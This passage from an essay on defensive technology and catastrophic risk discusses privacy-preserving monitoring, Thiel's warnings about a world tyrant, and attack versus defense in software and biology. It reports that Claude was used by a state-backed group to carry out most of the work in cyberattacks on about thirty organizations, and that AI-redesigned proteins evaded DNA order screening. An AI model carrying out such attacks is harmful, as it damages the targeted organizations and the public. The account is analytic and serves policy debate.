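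Limited permissions reduce the damage from a single failure and don't require a world authority. But agreement protects people only while they can refuse. A party with a decisive advantage could take what it wanted without trading, and would have little reason to limit its own permissions. The book relies on many powers remaining roughly equal. Nielsen is very skeptical that they will, because in information industries the winner often takes most of the market.

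A small group that wants to kill everyone will not sign any agreement. Protecting against such a group requires the book's shields or some other way to detect an attack.

### Checking for one forbidden thing

Bostrom's freedom tag records everything to find a few dangerous acts. In a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that monitoring need not work this way, using the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A guard who searches a bag by hand sees medicines, letters and everything else in it, but the dog reveals only whether the bag smells of explosives.

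Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose three shops sell a customer 20, 50 and 40 kilograms of a fertilizer that can also make bombs, and the police want to know about anyone who buys more than 100 kilograms in total. The first shop splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to 20, such as 713, −402 and −291, and sends one to each of three computers run by separate organizations. The other shops do the same. Each computer adds up the numbers it has received, and the three sums add up to 110. No single computer holds enough information to reveal what any shop sold. With further steps, the computers can hide even the total and report only that it is above 100.

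*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Garfinkel and colleagues, divides the problem into five parts. Nobody should see the data that goes in, and nobody should be able to work it out from the result. People also need to know that the data is genuine and that the computers did the calculation correctly. Finally, rules must determine who may ask which questions.

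Some systems already work partly like this. SecureDNA, a nonprofit, checks orders for made-to-order DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. Encryption keeps the orders hidden from SecureDNA and the list hidden from customers. This eases Szilard's problem, because the system can block a dangerous design without making it public.

The hidden list is also where abuse is most likely. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on their way to its online storage against a secret list of known images of child abuse. Schneier and other security experts warned that governments could demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Phone owners would have no way to tell. Apple dropped the plan the following year.

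The cryptography would work just as well if a government replaced the bomb ingredients on the list of forbidden things with banned books, so whoever chooses the list has most of the power. The organizations that run the computers could also secretly combine their numbers and recover the data. Choosing rival organizations makes this less likely, and the system could require all of them to approve any change to the list. Even if the list is chosen honestly, Freitas's question about resisting tyrants remains unanswered.

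Privacy-preserving monitoring could greatly reduce what people lose by being watched, but it does not ensure that everyone takes part. The check fails if a shop leaves its sales out of the system or a country refuses to join. Bostrom wanted strong global governance for this reason.

### Thiel's warning

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has argued that fear of a catastrophe might lead people to accept a tyrant. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the tyrant whom some Christians expect before the end of the world. According to The Washington Post and The Guardian, which reported on the lectures from recordings, Thiel argued such a ruler could create a world state by promising safety from dangers such as nuclear war and AI. He said a modern Antichrist would want to stop science, and named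 the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as people of that type.

Thiel had made a similar argument that June in an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He recalled *One World or None*, a short film that American atomic scientists released in 1946, and said Christians should fear the one world as much as the destruction. Douthat replied that an Antichrist might well use the tools Thiel was building. Palantir sells software that helps armies, police and immigration officials combine and search their records. Thiel said he obviously did not think he was doing the Antichrist's work. Palantir has said that it is not a surveillance company and that its customers control their own data.

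Douthat's reply exposes a gap in Thiel's lectures, which were mostly about the excuse for using surveillance tools. If the danger is a ruler who can see everything, the tools matter too. The reply does not refute Thiel's warning, which Caplan had given in much the same form without the theology.

Thiel's examples are also open to criticism. Yudkowsky's institute wants an international ban on superintelligence, but its draft treaty would let the United States and China keep their own armies. A fear can also be well founded even if a tyrant could exploit it. Thiel once gave large sums to Yudkowsky's institute, when it still hoped to build a friendly superintelligence.

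### If attack is much cheaper

Nielsen's main worry about d/acc is what he calls "recipes for ruin," technologies that could destroy civilization and are trivially easy to make once somebody knows how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks it is a good start but leaves the central problem unsolved.

All the proposals for spreading power could fail in that world. Markets and agreements depend on people wanting to live, and Brin's citizens might not see an attack until it began. Privacy-preserving monitoring could still help, but like the freedom tag, it would have to stop about 99.9 percent of attempts.

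Several weaker defenses might reach that figure together. If three defenses each stop 90 percent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past them all. But a careful attacker would look for a method that defeats all three, and then their failures would not be independent. Adding defenses therefore works better against accidents and careless attackers than against an expert who has studied the defenses.

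Nielsen suggests that the only sensible protection from a recipe for ruin may be for nobody to learn it. That would not require surveillance of everyone, but somebody would have to decide which research to avoid, with some idea of what it might reveal. A single group making that decision would have a great deal of power over science, but if many groups could make it, one of them might be careless.

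A monopoly does not automatically solve the problem either. Buterin argues that the center is often the source of the danger, and mentions the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but an agency that kept dangerous recipes to guard against them could leak one. How much this matters depends on how easy it is to attack, which differs between software and biology.

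### Attack and defense in software

Attackers have had the advantage online for decades. *Defense At Hyperscale* (Healey, 2016) attributes this partly to design decisions that made the internet open and easy to build on. Buterin gives cryptocurrency as a more hopeful example. Anyone who can break into users' wallets can steal hundreds of billions of dollars anonymously, yet most of the money has stayed safe for more than a decade.

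In February 2025, however, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind. They tampered with the software that the exchange's managers used to approve transfers rather than breaking the cryptography, so the managers signed away the money believing they were making a routine payment. Buterin had written in 2023 that wallets should do more to help people understand what they are signing.

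AI has since made both attack and defense cheaper. In August 2025, DARPA, the American defense research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that repair software without human help. The systems found 54 of the 63 faults the organizers planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 faults that nobody had planted. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

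For a short time, AI seemed much better at finding security faults than at exploiting them. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security faults in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 having the model try to turn faults into working attacks, and the model succeeded only twice. In April, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced working attacks 181 times in a similar test.

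Defenders still have one important advantage, because a company can run the same AI on its own program before releasing it and fix the faults an attacker would have found. Once the company fixes a fault, it can send the repair to every user at almost no cost. The advantage is smaller for old equipment that nobody updates, and it disappears if attackers get the better AI first.

Anthropic tried to prevent this by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and giving it first to selected companies and groups that maintain important software. This was probably sensible, but it meant that one company chose who could defend themselves. Defenders got their head start only because Anthropic had exclusive control for a while, which is the kind of power d/acc is supposed to make unnecessary.

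### Attack and defense in biology

Mistakes are harder to fix in biology than in software, because human bodies can't be updated the way computers can. AI has also made some existing safeguards easier to avoid. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes how researchers used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. The software that DNA companies use to screen orders missed many of them. After its makers improved it, it caught an average of about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

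The remaining 3 percent is far too much if every miss leads to a catastrophe, but ordering DNA is only one step, and the later steps take practical skill. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks like those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the main series of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on several individual tasks. The trial shows that practical skill was still a barrier for people using AI from the middle of 2025, but today's models are much more capable, so it may not remain one.

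Partial defenses can stop a contagious disease. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends because buildings filter their air and 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home in response to test results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect four others and that filters cut this to two. If the 60 percent neither catch nor spread the disease, each case leads to only 0.8 new ones. A thousand infections would then cause about 4,000 more before the outbreak died out, without anyone having to identify the attacker or watch people's homes.

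The same defenses would fail against a disease as contagious as measles. If each infected person would normally infect twelve others, the filters and masks would reduce this to 2.4, and the disease would keep spreading. An attacker could also release a virus in many places at once, or choose one that spreads for weeks before anyone notices it. Stronger filters, better masks and faster vaccines would help, and most of these work even if no one knows in advance which virus is coming.

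But people have to pay for these defenses before they need them. In August 2025 the US health department began canceling 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines are among the fastest to design against a new virus.
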